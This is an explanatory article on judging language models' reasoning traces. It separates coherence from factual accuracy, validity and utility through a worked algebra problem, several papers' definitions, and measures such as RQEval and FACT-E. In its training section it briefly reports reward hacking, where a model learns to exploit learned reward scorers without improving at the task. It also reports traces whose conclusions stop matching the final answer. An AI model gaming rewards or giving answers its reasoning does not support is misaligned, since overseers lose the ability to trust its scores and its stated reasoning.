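# Coherence in the step-by-step reasoning of language models, and how it differs from factual accuracy

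## What is a reasoning trace, and how is it usually judged?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, based on the text so far. Given a mathematics problem or a logic puzzle, it usually writes out its working before stating its answer. This working is a reasoning trace, which many researchers call a chain of thought. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the trace from the final answer and from the query, which contains the question and any documents that come with it.

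People usually judge a reasoning trace by checking whether the final answer is right, whether the individual statements are true, or whether any step contains a mistake. Some training methods also rely on these checks. Coherence is a further property that requires each step to be supported by the question, accepted background knowledge, or earlier steps.

### Why models write out their working, and what training rewards

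Models get more problems right when they write the steps down. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) gave a model with 6 billion parameters extra training on school mathematics. The model solved 20.6% of problems when trained to write full solutions, but only 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone. A trace also gives people something to inspect when they want to debug a model or audit its decisions.

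Developers now train models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes this method as a standard part of the later stages of training. The model attempts a problem several times. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt, compares it with a stored correct answer and assigns a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely.

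The reward can be very simple. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the sum of two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags. They left out learned models that score answers or steps because, in their experience, such scorers are open to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without getting better at the task. The full DeepSeek-R1 went through more stages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), since updated to cover newer models, lists the added rewards as one for consistent use of language and, later, others for helpfulness and safety. None of these added rewards checks individual steps.

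The steps therefore affect the reward only through the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) describes this kind of outcome reward as a single number for the whole attempt, which is reliable if the checking program is reliable but gives no direct information about which steps were useful. A muddled derivation gets full marks for accuracy if it reaches the right number, while an arithmetic slip at the end of a sound derivation reduces the accuracy reward to zero.

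Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, measured how reinforcement learning on final answers affects the reasoning steps. They taught a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to lay out its reasoning in a fixed format, then applied this training on school arithmetic problems. Final-answer accuracy rose from 44.6% to 76.0%. The share of correct arithmetic statements in the traces barely changed, from 63.8% to 65.8%, and the share of cases in which the final answer matched the trace's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in chess with two models of 8 billion parameters.

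The decline is not universal. Yu and colleagues trained a model of 3 billion parameters on 40 puzzle-like tasks and tested whether a second model reached the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. Scores on this test fell for 17 of the 40 tasks. Training on answers can make the reasoning better or worse, because the reward does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

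### Steps, claims and ground truth

To judge a trace in detail, an evaluator must first divide it into steps. A step is usually a sentence or a paragraph, and the simplest method is to split the trace at every full stop or blank line. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that a trace's layout depends heavily on the texts that developers used in training, so the same rule can produce long steps for one model and short ones for another. Some researchers ask a language model to divide the trace instead.

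A claim is a single statement that a judge can call true or false. One step may contain several claims. For example, "the slope is −3/2, so p must be 8" contains two. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025) define a claim as an atomic proposition. They do not specify exactly where one claim ends and the next begins, and they use a language model to do the splitting.

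Judging a claim also requires something to judge it against. Rubin-Toles and colleagues use the term ground truth for the statements that a judge accepts without further information or context, which might come from a reference work such as Wikipedia or a mathematics textbook. The ground truth can change with the question. In most problems a solver may assume that the square root of 2 is irrational, but not when the problem is to prove it.

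### Three sets of problems

Much of the research on traces draws on three datasets.

Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems with written solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts this to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 cookies per person.

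*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduces MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions. The problems cover seven subjects, including geometry, and are rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A program puts the final answers into a standard form, so that each problem has only one correct answer, and then marks them by exact match.

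*FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a collection of model responses in which people have marked the errors, and researchers use it to test automatic error detectors. The responses are ChatGPT's answers to questions from five domains: world knowledge, science and technology, writing and recommendation, reasoning, and mathematics. The reasoning questions come partly from GSM8K and the mathematics questions partly from MATH. The paper's table of statistics lists 847 responses (the accompanying text gives 817), including 208 in reasoning and 194 in mathematics. Annotators found at least one error in 22.6% of the reasoning responses and 33.0% of the mathematics responses. These figures describe ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

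### A worked example

The following problem comes from MATH, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues use it to illustrate their method. The points (2, −5), (p, −14) and (p + 2, −17) lie on a straight line, and so does the point (13, q). What is p + q? The model's solution consists of eight claims:

1. The slope of the line is −3/2 (from the second and third points).
2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2) (from the first and second points).
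3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2).
4. Solving this gives p = 8.
5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11 (from the first point and the last).
6. Setting this equal to −3/2 gives −3/2 = (q + 5)/11.
7. Solving this gives q = −16.5.
8. Therefore p + q = 8 + (−16.5) = −8.5.

The first six claims are correct, but claim 7 is wrong. Multiplying both sides of the equation in claim 6 by 11 gives q + 5 = −16.5, and the solution doesn't subtract the 5. The true value of q is −21.5, so the true sum is −13.5. Claim 8 correctly adds the numbers from claims 4 and 7, but its total is wrong because the number from claim 7 is wrong.

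### Judging by the final answer

A program that checks only the answer compares −8.5 with −13.5 and marks the solution wrong. It gives no credit for claims 1 to 6 and doesn't show where the solution went wrong.

Checking only the final answer takes the least effort of any way to judge a model, and in mathematics it needs no human marker once someone has stored the correct answers. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls plain answer matching brittle, because a model may solve a problem correctly and write the answer in another form. For example, a program needs some algebra to match −27/2 to a stored answer of −13.5, so modern systems often combine exact matching with symbolic simplification.

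A more serious problem is that the final answer is weak evidence about the steps that led to it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriLogic* that a correct answer may follow invalid reasoning, and that valid steps may appear in a response that ends wrongly, as six of them do here. Cobbe and colleagues had already encountered the first case when they trained a second model to recognise good solutions. They labelled each training solution by its final answer alone, so some solutions with flawed reasoning were labelled as good. Correct answers with invalid reasoning are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the ProcessBench benchmark, where the rate of invalid traces with correct answers reaches 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems.

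### Judging claim by claim

The second approach checks whether each claim is true, a property called factuality. It grew out of work on texts such as biographies, where a claim about a person's birthplace is true or false regardless of the rest of the text. FActScore, a common test of this type, breaks a text into atomic facts and compares each with a knowledge source. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied the approach to the MATH dataset by treating the steps of a solution as claims.

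In the worked example, a judge who can see the question, which is needed to interpret p and q, will mark claims 1 to 6 true and claims 7 and 8 false. This is much more informative than marking the whole trace "wrong", but claims 7 and 8 get the same mark even though only one of them introduces an error.

Who assigns the labels matters a good deal. Mohri and Hashimoto found extensive errors in earlier annotations by crowd-workers, so they labelled the claims themselves as factual, subjective, unverifiable or false. FELM also tried crowd-workers but ended up using six expert annotators, including some of the paper's authors. Two annotators agreed on about 94% of segments in mathematics and reasoning, compared with 81.5% in world knowledge, where they had to search for evidence and judge its reliability.

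FELM's labels differ from claim-level factuality in two ways. First, Chen, Zhao and colleagues had annotators mark segments of the original text, because they reasoned that users want to see errors highlighted where they occur and that an extracted claim may not match any one stretch of text. Second, they count faulty logic and wrong calculations as factual errors, so every error in the mathematics and reasoning domains is labeled a "reasoning error". A negative label in those domains can mean a false statement, a bad inference or both.

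### Judging step by step

The third approach is to check whether each step is valid, meaning that it follows from its premises without a logical or arithmetic error. Claim 8 now passes, because 8 plus −16.5 is −8.5. The solution therefore has a wrong answer, two false claims and one faulty step.

Human annotators can make this judgement if the instructions are clear about what to take for granted. Rubin-Toles and colleagues asked annotators whether each claim would be true if all the claims it relied on were true. If a claim relied on no others, the annotators checked it directly against the ground truth.

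Human grading is slow and expensive, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's text. Lee and Hockenmaier describe three formats. The judge can grade the trace as a whole, find the first faulty step, or assess a single step given the question and the steps before it. On the worked example, an accurate judge would report "there is an error" in the first format and "claim 7" in the second. In the third, it would reject claim 7. It would accept claim 8 if it took the earlier steps as given, but reject it if it recalculated everything from the question. LLM judges also make mistakes, and Kim and colleagues object to using them in training because they are expensive to run and add noise to the reward.

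A process reward model is a more specialised tool, usually a language model with a small extra component trained to output a numerical score for each step. It can supply the step-level reward that answer checking lacks. Its scores depend on its training data, which Lee and Hockenmaier sort into two types. The first is labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect, and the second is estimates of how likely a language model is to reach the right answer if it continues from a given step. A reward model trained on the first type should accept the addition in claim 8, but one trained on the second should give it a low score, since by then the solution has settled on the wrong total.

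Process reward models are only approximations. *VeriGate* warns that they can be biased or poorly calibrated, and that a model can learn to exploit them during training. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use them because of this risk of exploitation.

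## What makes a chain of reasoning coherent?

Checking answers, claims and inferences can fail to reveal a missing step. Suppose an editor deletes claim 2, which gives the slope as −9/(p − 2), from the eight-claim solution. Claim 3 then sets −3/2 equal to −9/(p − 2). The equation is still true, but the reader can't tell where the expression on the right came from. The deletion makes the solution less coherent without adding a false statement.

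### Four criteria for a step

Lee and Hockenmaier sorted the criteria that researchers apply to reasoning traces into four groups:

- Groundedness: the step is true according to the query (the question and any supplied documents).
- Validity: the step contains no error. In some work this means that it follows from earlier steps or at least doesn't contradict them. In mathematics it usually means that the calculation is right.
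- Coherence: the previous steps satisfy the step's preconditions, which are the quantities, definitions and facts that the step uses without establishing them itself.
- Utility: the step helps to reach the correct final answer.

Their example of incoherence is a trace that includes the step "Next, we add 42 to 16" when no earlier step explained the 42. The addition may be correct, but the reader doesn't know what the 42 represents or why it belongs in the sum. They mention only previous steps as a source of preconditions, but the question has to count too, since the coordinates in claims 1, 2 and 5 of the worked example come directly from it.

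Claims 1 to 6 of that example meet all four criteria. Claim 7 is coherent because it starts from the equation in claim 6, but it is invalid because its algebra is wrong. Claim 8 is coherent and valid because it correctly adds two numbers from earlier claims. It fails only on utility, because the resulting answer is wrong. Both claims are grounded, since neither misstates information given in the question. Copying the point (2, −5) as (2, 5) would have been a groundedness error.

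Groundedness and validity can be hard to tell apart, and the same step can fail on both counts. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the false statement that Albert Einstein died in 1965. The statement is ungrounded if the query gives his year of death as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, because those premises lead to 1955.

### Deleting and shuffling steps

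The survey's notion of coherence goes back to *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022), which defined it as correct order, meaning that no step relies on a later one. In the paper's example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A solution that states "32 + 42 = 74" before introducing 32 or 42 lacks coherence.

Shuffling the first six claims of the worked example has the same effect. In the order 4, 1, 6, 3, 5, 2, the solution opens with p = 8, with no equation to support it, and claim 6 uses the expression (q + 5)/11 before claim 5 introduces it. All six claims remain true, because their truth doesn't depend on their position, and a capable solver could still derive each of them from the question. But the solution no longer shows the reader how one claim leads to the next.

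Deleting a step has a similar effect. Lee and Hockenmaier say that if a correct trace loses its third step, the fourth becomes incoherent but stays valid, because someone could eventually deduce it from the query and the remaining steps.

Steps can sometimes be rearranged without making the chain incoherent. The order 1, 5, 6, 2, 3, 4 puts the work on q before the work on p, but every claim still comes after its support. Coherence rules out orders in which a claim comes before its support, and this usually leaves several acceptable orders.

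Wang and colleagues also tested how these faults in a prompt's worked examples affect accuracy, using OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. The model's accuracy was 48.5% with sound examples and 39.5% with examples whose reasoning was invalid. Shuffling both the numbers and the wording of sound examples reduced accuracy more than invalid reasoning did, to 23.1%.

The comparison is imperfect, however. One of the invalid examples contains the step "45 − 6 = 39", and nothing in the problem or the earlier steps explains the 6. Wang and colleagues describe such examples as still appearing coherent overall, but this step has the same fault as the unexplained 42. The experiment also tested what a 2022 model learned from its prompt, not the quality of the reasoning traces that models write. None of the changes made a significant difference for Flan-PaLM, which was trained directly on both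 kinds of task in the study.

### A formal definition

Rubin-Toles and colleagues turned the idea into a condition on a whole list of claims, which they call coherent factuality. Let X be the question and C the ground truth. An ordered list of distinct claims (y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) is coherently factual if:

for every i from 1 to n, yᵢ is deducible from (y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), X and C.

In words, each claim must be deducible from the claims before it, the question and the ground truth. Claims 1 and 2 of the worked example follow from the coordinates in the question. Claim 3 follows from claims 1 and 2, and claim 4 from claim 3. Claim 5 follows from the question alone, and claim 6 from claims 1 and 5. Claim 7 doesn't follow from anything available at that point. Because every claim must meet the condition, this one failure disqualifies the eight-claim list, even though claim 8 follows from the claims before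 it.

Order matters because a claim may draw only on what comes earlier. For example, a solution has to define a variable before using it. Mohri and Hashimoto's measure of factuality, by contrast, treats a response as a set of separate claims, so their order doesn't affect the result.

If a list is coherently factual, so is every prefix (opening portion) of it, because the test for each claim depends on earlier claims but not later ones. The first six claims of the worked example pass, so the first five and the first four do too. Adding claims at the end can't fix a list that has already gone wrong at claim 7. A closing portion of a coherently factual list, however, may fail the test. For example, a list that starts at claim 6 opens with an equation between two slopes whose values haven't been worked out.

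Rubin-Toles and colleagues also assume that a claim deducible from some earlier claims stays deducible when the list contains other good claims. They consider this assumption benign, and it is reasonable in logic. But a human reader may well lose track of the argument when a solution puts twenty correct but unneeded lines between a premise and its use, and the definition doesn't account for that.

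When the task is to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, a judge has to remove that fact from the ground truth. Otherwise, under this definition, the single sentence "the square root of 2 is irrational" would count as a coherently factual proof, although it assumes its own conclusion. The worked example has a similar hidden assumption, because comparing slopes makes sense only if any two points on a line give the same slope. A judge can take that for granted here, but not in a lesson meant to establish it.

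The definition doesn't require a response to be relevant. A response can ignore the question as long as it doesn't contradict it. For example, "A triangle has three sides, a square has four, so together they have seven" would satisfy the definition as a response to the problem about p and q. Rubin-Toles and colleagues left relevance out because the models they studied consistently tried to answer the question. Wang and colleagues also kept relevance separate from coherence. One of their test examples answers the chocolate problem with a calculation about Patricia, a woman growing her hair to donate it. Each step prepares the next, so the example is coherent in their sense. But it would fail the test for coherent factuality, because neither the question nor the ground truth contains any facts about Patricia.

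### Does a faulty inference break coherence?

The two accounts classify the error in claim 7 differently. For Lee and Hockenmaier, it breaks only validity, because the solver had the right equation but solved it wrongly, so no precondition was missing. For Rubin-Toles and colleagues, it breaks both validity and coherence. Under their definition of coherent factuality, a wrongly derived claim isn't deducible. They describe this notion as imposing coherence by requiring both correctness and substantiation, and claim 7 has neither.

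Distinguishing the two faults is useful in practice because they need different repairs. If claim 2 is missing, someone has to restore it but can leave the later claims unchanged. If claim 7 is wrong, someone has to redo the algebra and also correct claim 8. A single verdict of "not coherently factual" doesn't show which repair the solution needs.

The case for combining the two faults is that a solution with either one isn't safe to rely on. The boundary between them is also blurred. For example, a solution might go directly from the two slopes in claims 1 and 2 to the statement p = 9. The solver may have made a mistake in steps that the solution doesn't show, or may have skipped those steps and guessed. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether this is a bad inference or a missing step.

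Lee and Hockenmaier are not entirely consistent about what makes a step valid. They define validity through logical consequence, which requires earlier steps to directly entail the step, but when they contrast validity with coherence, they require only that someone could eventually deduce it. Under the stricter definition, deleting claim 2 could make claim 3 invalid as well as incoherent, which would narrow the distinction between validity and coherence.

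Other researchers draw this distinction differently or don't draw it at all. Lee and Hockenmaier note that earlier work often treats coherence as a type of validity. For example, the survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (2023) defines validity as the correctness and coherence of a reasoning chain. It also recommends ensuring coherence first if the reasoning in a prompt has to be incorrect, which implies that incorrect reasoning can still be coherent.

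In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) use "trace coherence" to mean the absence of errors in the reasoning steps. They hold that a valid trace is always coherent, but a coherent trace may be invalid. Lee and Hockenmaier, however, allow a step to be valid and incoherent. The two teams don't disagree about any trace, because they use "valid" and "coherent" for different properties.

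The usages differ widely in how they treat omitted steps. Samineni and colleagues give a problem in which Alice buys 3,600 acorns for nine times the $6,000 that Bob paid. The model's solution correctly gives her total as $54,000 and the price as $15 per acorn, but it doesn't show the division of 54,000 by 3,600. Samineni and colleagues classify this omission as a "False Rule" error, the same category as using the wrong formula. On Lee and Hockenmaier's account, the solution would be valid, but the omission might be a lapse in coherence.

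The word "coherence" by itself is more useful in the survey's narrower sense, because no other term covers the fault it describes. "Coherent factuality" can then keep its meaning of the joint requirement.

### How much may a step leave unsaid?

Rubin-Toles and colleagues deliberately left "deducible" undefined. They regard deducibility as subjective and dependent on context, since a claim may follow immediately for a professional mathematician but not for a child in primary school. They say only that it is stricter than implication. Whatever is deducible from the ground truth is also implied by it, but some implied claims may not be deducible.

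The definition works only if there is a limit on how much reasoning one step may skip. The question about p and q implies that p + q = −13.5. If "deducible" meant "implied", a response consisting of that one equation would be coherently factual, and deleting claim 2 would not make the reasoning incoherent. The definition doesn't set the limit, so the person or model judging the trace has to.

Whether a step leaves out too much can depend on one small calculation. Rubin-Toles and colleagues show two versions of a solution to an equation in w. One goes from 1⅙ = w × 42/3 to 7/6 = 14w in a single step. The other first simplifies the right-hand side to 14w and then rewrites 1⅙ as 7/6. Most adults could divide 42 by 3 without help, but a pupil learning fractions might need to see the calculation. Rubin-Toles and colleagues similarly note that a solution can leave arithmetic implicit in a complex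 theorem, but that arithmetic may be central in simple algebra.

Trained annotators disagree about such cases too. WorldTree V2, a collection of explanations for school science questions, contains the statement "A part of something is present in that something". Lee and Hockenmaier report that Dalvi and colleagues marked this step as necessary in 2021, while Ott and colleagues marked it as unnecessary in 2023. The statement is true, but whether a reader needs to see it depends on which reader the annotators have in mind. Lee and Hockenmaier conclude that coherence is more subjective than the other three criteria. They find no consensus on which steps a model may omit and call for a large set of human judgements on the question.

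One response is to state the missing premises explicitly. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a method that translates each step into a logical formula and checks it against the statements already established. If those statements neither entail nor contradict the step, a language model proposes premises that might support it. These can come from the problem ("Charlie is Bob's son"), from a supporting document, or from common sense ("a father is a parent"). The method discards proposals that conflict with the established statements. A reader can then see which premises each step depends on, but someone still has to decide whether the original trace should have included them.

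Another response is to specify in advance how much the reader may contribute. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instructs its LLM judge not to use outside knowledge or fill in missing proof steps with its own solution. The acorn solution would probably lose marks under these instructions, whereas most adults would supply the division and read on. Neither verdict is wrong, so a coherence score is hard to interpret without a description of the reader it assumes.

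### Where the word came from, and what else it means

Researchers scored coherence and factual accuracy separately in summaries before they turned to reasoning traces. For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected human ratings of computer-written summaries of 100 news articles. Expert raters gave each summary separate scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models* (2021) describes coherence as "the collective quality of all sentences" and consistency as "the factual alignment between the summary and document".

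The experts' consistency and coherence scores sometimes differed. They gave 5.0 for consistency but only 3.3 for coherence to one summary, which described a Buckingham Palace guard slipping on a manhole cover and reported the slip twice in succession. Automatic measures also correlated differently with the two scores. A count of the three-word sequences that a summary shares with reference summaries had a correlation of 0.71 with the experts' consistency scores, the highest of any measure tested, but only 0.22 with their coherence scores. Consistency here means agreement with a source document, so it is closer to groundedness than to truth in general.

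In *ROSCOE*, Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) applied this kind of evaluation to step-by-step reasoning. Their nine error types include separate ones for factuality, arithmetic, missing steps and "coherency", which covers steps that contradict each other or don't follow a cohesive story. Under this scheme, the deleted claim 2 would most naturally count as a missing step, and claim 7 as an arithmetic error. *ROSCOE* also has a group of scores for "language coherence", meaning whether the text flows naturally. The paper therefore uses the word in two senses, and neither matches Lee and Hockenmaier's.

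*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) aims to assess whether each step follows from the previous ones, but the flaw in its worked example is a contradiction. A model plans a program that will analyse a list of numbers and draw a chart. The second step of the plan has the program do this for every input, but the third has it stop early if the list is empty. The annotators mark the third step as incoherent because it conflicts with the second. The trace scores 0.67 because two of its three transitions are sound.

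*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) defines coherence as steps that flow smoothly from one to the next. Its scoring guide takes off points for abrupt transitions, missing connecting logic and dangling references, while wrong calculations fall under utility. Claims can be deducible even when the chain doesn't flow smoothly. For example, if claim 5 of the worked example is moved between claims 2 and 3, every claim up to claim 6 is still deducible. But "setting these equal" in claim 3 now follows three expressions for the slope, so the reader has to work out which two "these" refers to.

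Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) use the loosest definition in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*. They had models insert errors into their own traces, then had annotators check whether a sample of the results still made sense. A trace counted as coherent if it was a recognisable attempt at the question that discussed the right things and moved towards an answer, even with wrong numbers and faulty logic. This definition requires relevance, which coherent factuality does not.

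Some scoring guides combine several of these meanings, so a low score could reflect quite different faults. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), written for medical answers, gives the lowest coherence score to a trace that contradicts itself, puts its steps in an unusable order or relies on information it never introduced. To get the top score, a trace must establish relevant premises before using them. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* groups abrupt jumps with contradictions and unresolved self-corrections, and scores completeness separately.

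The eight-claim solution gets a different verdict depending on which meaning a judge adopts:

| Meaning of "coherent" | Where it appears | Verdict on the eight-claim solution |
|---|---|---|
| No step contradicts another | *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* | Fails if the judge puts q = −16.5 back into claim 6, but may pass on a quick reading |
| The text flows smoothly | *Filtered Reasoning Score*; the language scores of Golovneva and colleagues | Passes |
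| The steps contain no error of any kind | Samineni and colleagues | Fails at claim 7 |
| The text is a recognisable attempt at the question | Aggarwal and colleagues | Passes |
| Repeated attempts agree | Work on self-consistency | Does not apply to a single solution |

The last row covers self-consistency, a method in which a model answers the same question several times and a program picks the most common answer. This measures agreement between separate traces, not whether the steps within any one trace support each other. Five attempts could all reach −13.5 through badly disordered working. The name can be confusing, particularly because Golovneva and colleagues also use "Self-Consistency" as the name of a score for contradictions between the steps of a single trace.

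## How is coherence measured, and how reliable are the measures?

For some simple problems, a program can check coherence exactly. If someone has written the correct solution as a graph, with quantities as points and calculations as arrows, the program can match each step of a trace to an arrow and check that the steps come in a workable order. Lee and Hockenmaier describe such rule-based measures for arithmetic word problems and for questions about linked facts. They doubt that the approach extends to commonsense reasoning or harder mathematics, where solutions are not easily represented as graphs. For those tasks, researchers use language models to judge the steps. The flaws these measures can detect depend on which part of the trace the model is given and which question it has to answer about that part.

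### Entailment and contradiction models

A natural language inference model is trained to predict whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

*ROSCOE*, a suite of scores by Golovneva and colleagues, includes one that checks for contradictions between the steps of a trace and another that checks for contradictions between the steps and the question. Other scores use sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning), for example to estimate whether a step is missing.

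*ReCEval* (2023) treats a trace as an informal proof and scores it on correctness and informativeness. A step is correct if it makes a valid inference from information in the step itself, the earlier steps or the question. It is informative if it adds something new that helps to derive the answer. As Lee and Hockenmaier explain, *ReCEval* combines an entailment model with a quantity called conditional V-information, which measures how much a piece of text helps a model to predict something else. For a question q, an answer a and a text t, it is:

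CVI = log g(a | q, t) − log g′(a | q)

Here g is a model that predicts the answer with the text, and g′ is a model that predicts it without the text. If including a step raises the probability of the answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. This is a natural measure of utility, but it can misrepresent coherence. A step that states the final answer with no support would score very well because it makes the answer easy to predict.

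A recent measure in this family uses only contradictions. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, propose a framework called RQEval with six scores, for correctness, consistency, robustness, efficiency, stability and "local logical coherence". To compute the coherence score, a program splits the trace into sentences and gives each neighbouring pair to a small inference model. For a trace with n sentences, the score is:

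1 − (number of neighbouring pairs labelled as contradictions) / (n − 1)

The eight-claim solution about points on a line has seven neighbouring pairs. If the model labelled one of them a contradiction, the score would be 6/7, or about 0.86. The model would need to do algebra to detect the error in claim 7, where q = −16.5 doesn't solve the equation in claim 6. If it labelled no pair a contradiction, the solution would get the maximum score of 1.

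The score also doesn't directly detect missing steps. If an editor deletes claim 2, claim 3 comes right after claim 1 and doesn't contradict it, so the score may not fall. Two sentences about different subjects don't contradict each other either. A trace with only one sentence scores 1 because it has no pairs to compare. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that such an answer may contain no reasoning, and say the score shows only that the model detected no local contradiction.

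One study tested seven language models on 975 questions from GSM8K, two other public benchmarks and a set of its own. The smallest models scored well on coherence. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, had the highest coherence score (0.860) and the lowest accuracy (42.6%). Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy (78.3%) and a coherence score of 0.836. Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was −0.083, which is not statistically significant.

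Şenol and colleagues conclude that the coherence score provides information that accuracy doesn't. That may be true, but random noise would also be uncorrelated with accuracy. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.435 to 0.291, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. Whether the score is informative or just noise matters because it makes up 35% of the total in RQEval's suggested weights for legal and compliance work, more than any other score.

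In long traces, newer models often try an approach, reject it and start again. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing step-level measures weren't designed for this. A sentence such as "Wait, this reasoning is not correct" conflicts with what came before it, so a contradiction detector may penalise a model for correcting its own mistake.

### LLM judges with a rubric

An LLM judge takes the question, some or all of the trace, and a rubric (written instructions for grading), and returns a score or a label, often with an explanation. Unlike a contradiction model, it can answer a direct question about coherence, such as whether a step uses a quantity that hasn't been introduced. In Lee and Hockenmaier's tally of published measures, LLM judges are the only type that at least three works had used for coherence. Some developers train a judge to write an explanation and then give a numerical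 score based on it.

The rubric determines which meaning of coherence the judge scores. Even if the rubric is clear, the judge may apply it badly.

In *FACT-E*, Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026) identify two reasons why a judge may approve a chain whose steps don't imply one another. One is self-affirmation bias, the judge's tendency to rate its own text highly. The other is the use of statistical shortcuts, because two sentences that share many words or often appear together in the training data can look connected even if neither supports the other.

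Sun and colleagues give the example of asking what 1 raised to the power 2^235423523 equals. In one solution, a model wrote that the key property is that any number raised to the power of 0 is 1, then added that 1 raised to any power is 1. The answer is right, but the remark about the power of 0 doesn't support it. They found that conventional self-assessment gave this solution about the same score as a more direct one.

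### Comparing a chain with damaged versions of itself

FACT-E has the judge compare two continuations of the same opening to try to separate real connections between steps from the judge's bias. Sun and colleagues call the quality they measure "intra-chain faithfulness", meaning that the steps depend logically on one another and have correct content. Faithfulness more often means how far a trace reflects the process that produced the model's answer, which FACT-E doesn't measure.

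The program splits a trace after one of its steps, keeps the opening, and has a language model write a new continuation with a deliberate fault. Sun and colleagues list five types of fault: a wrong operation, a swapped concept, an unjustified generalisation, reordered logic and a contradiction. The judge then sees the original and faulty continuations and picks the better one.

In one example, a right triangle has sin D = 0.7, and the side opposite D has length 7. The original continuation calculates a hypotenuse of 10, then uses the Pythagorean theorem to get √51 for the remaining side. The damaged continuation treats the remaining side as the hypotenuse and gets 10. Both continuations follow the same opening and read fluently, so the judge has to look at the reasoning to tell them apart.

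The inserted fault serves as an instrumental variable, an outside change that lets a researcher estimate an effect despite a hidden source of bias. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 to the score of anything it wrote. If it would otherwise give the original 0.6 and the damaged version 0.2, it gives them 0.9 and 0.5 instead. Both scores are too high, but the difference between them is still 0.4.

In practice, FACT-E doesn't calculate this difference from scores. It counts how often the judge picks the original:

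F = (number of comparisons won by the original) / (number of fault types × number of split points)

A solution with eight steps has seven split points, so testing five fault types at each gives 35 comparisons. If the original wins 28 of them, F is 0.8. A "lightweight" version tests only a few randomly chosen split points, usually three.

FACT-E also prompts the judge several times to assess whether the chain leads to the correct answer, and averages the probability of its "yes" responses, counting each "no" as zero. The final score is R = F × C, where C is this average. If C were 0.9 in the example above, R would be 0.72. The lightweight and standard versions both discard a chain with C = 0 without examining its steps. The two triangle solutions scored 0.998 and 0, and the solution with the irrelevant remark about the power of 0 scored 0.596.

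That last score shows that FACT-E penalises irrelevance as well as missing support. The remark about the power of 0 is irrelevant, but it satisfies the definition of coherent factuality because it is true and follows from standard mathematics. The comparison also measures quality only relative to a damaged version, so a solution that skips a necessary step may still be judged better than one that uses the wrong formula.

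Sun and colleagues tested whether FACT-E could choose good solutions. For each question, a model produced several solutions, FACT-E picked the one with the highest score, and a program checked its answer. They ran the test with three repetitions on 500 questions each from GSM8K, MATH and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The table compares FACT-E's accuracy with that of a single solution and that of self-consistency, which takes the most common answer.

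| Model and task | Single solution | Self-consistency | FACT-E, lightweight | FACT-E, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K | 92.40% | 92.80% | 93.98% | 91.80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, MATH | 78.69% | 82.79% | 85.52% | 86.61% |
| GPT-4o-mini, CommonsenseQA | 83.00% | 82.10% | 85.20% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GSM8K | 96.00% | 96.40% | 97.20% | 97.30% |
| DeepSeek-V3, MATH | 85.52% | 93.17% | 90.32% | 94.81% |
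| DeepSeek-V3, CommonsenseQA | 83.80% | 85.00% | 89.00% | 84.90% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 93.20% | 93.20% | 93.20% | 93.40% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH | 93.17% | 92.90% | 94.26% | 92.90% |
| Qwen3-14B, CommonsenseQA | 83.00% | 82.80% | 83.60% | 85.60% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GSM8K | 77.60% | 80.60% | 81.40% | 77.00% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, MATH | 52.18% | 51.09% | 52.18% | 54.09% |
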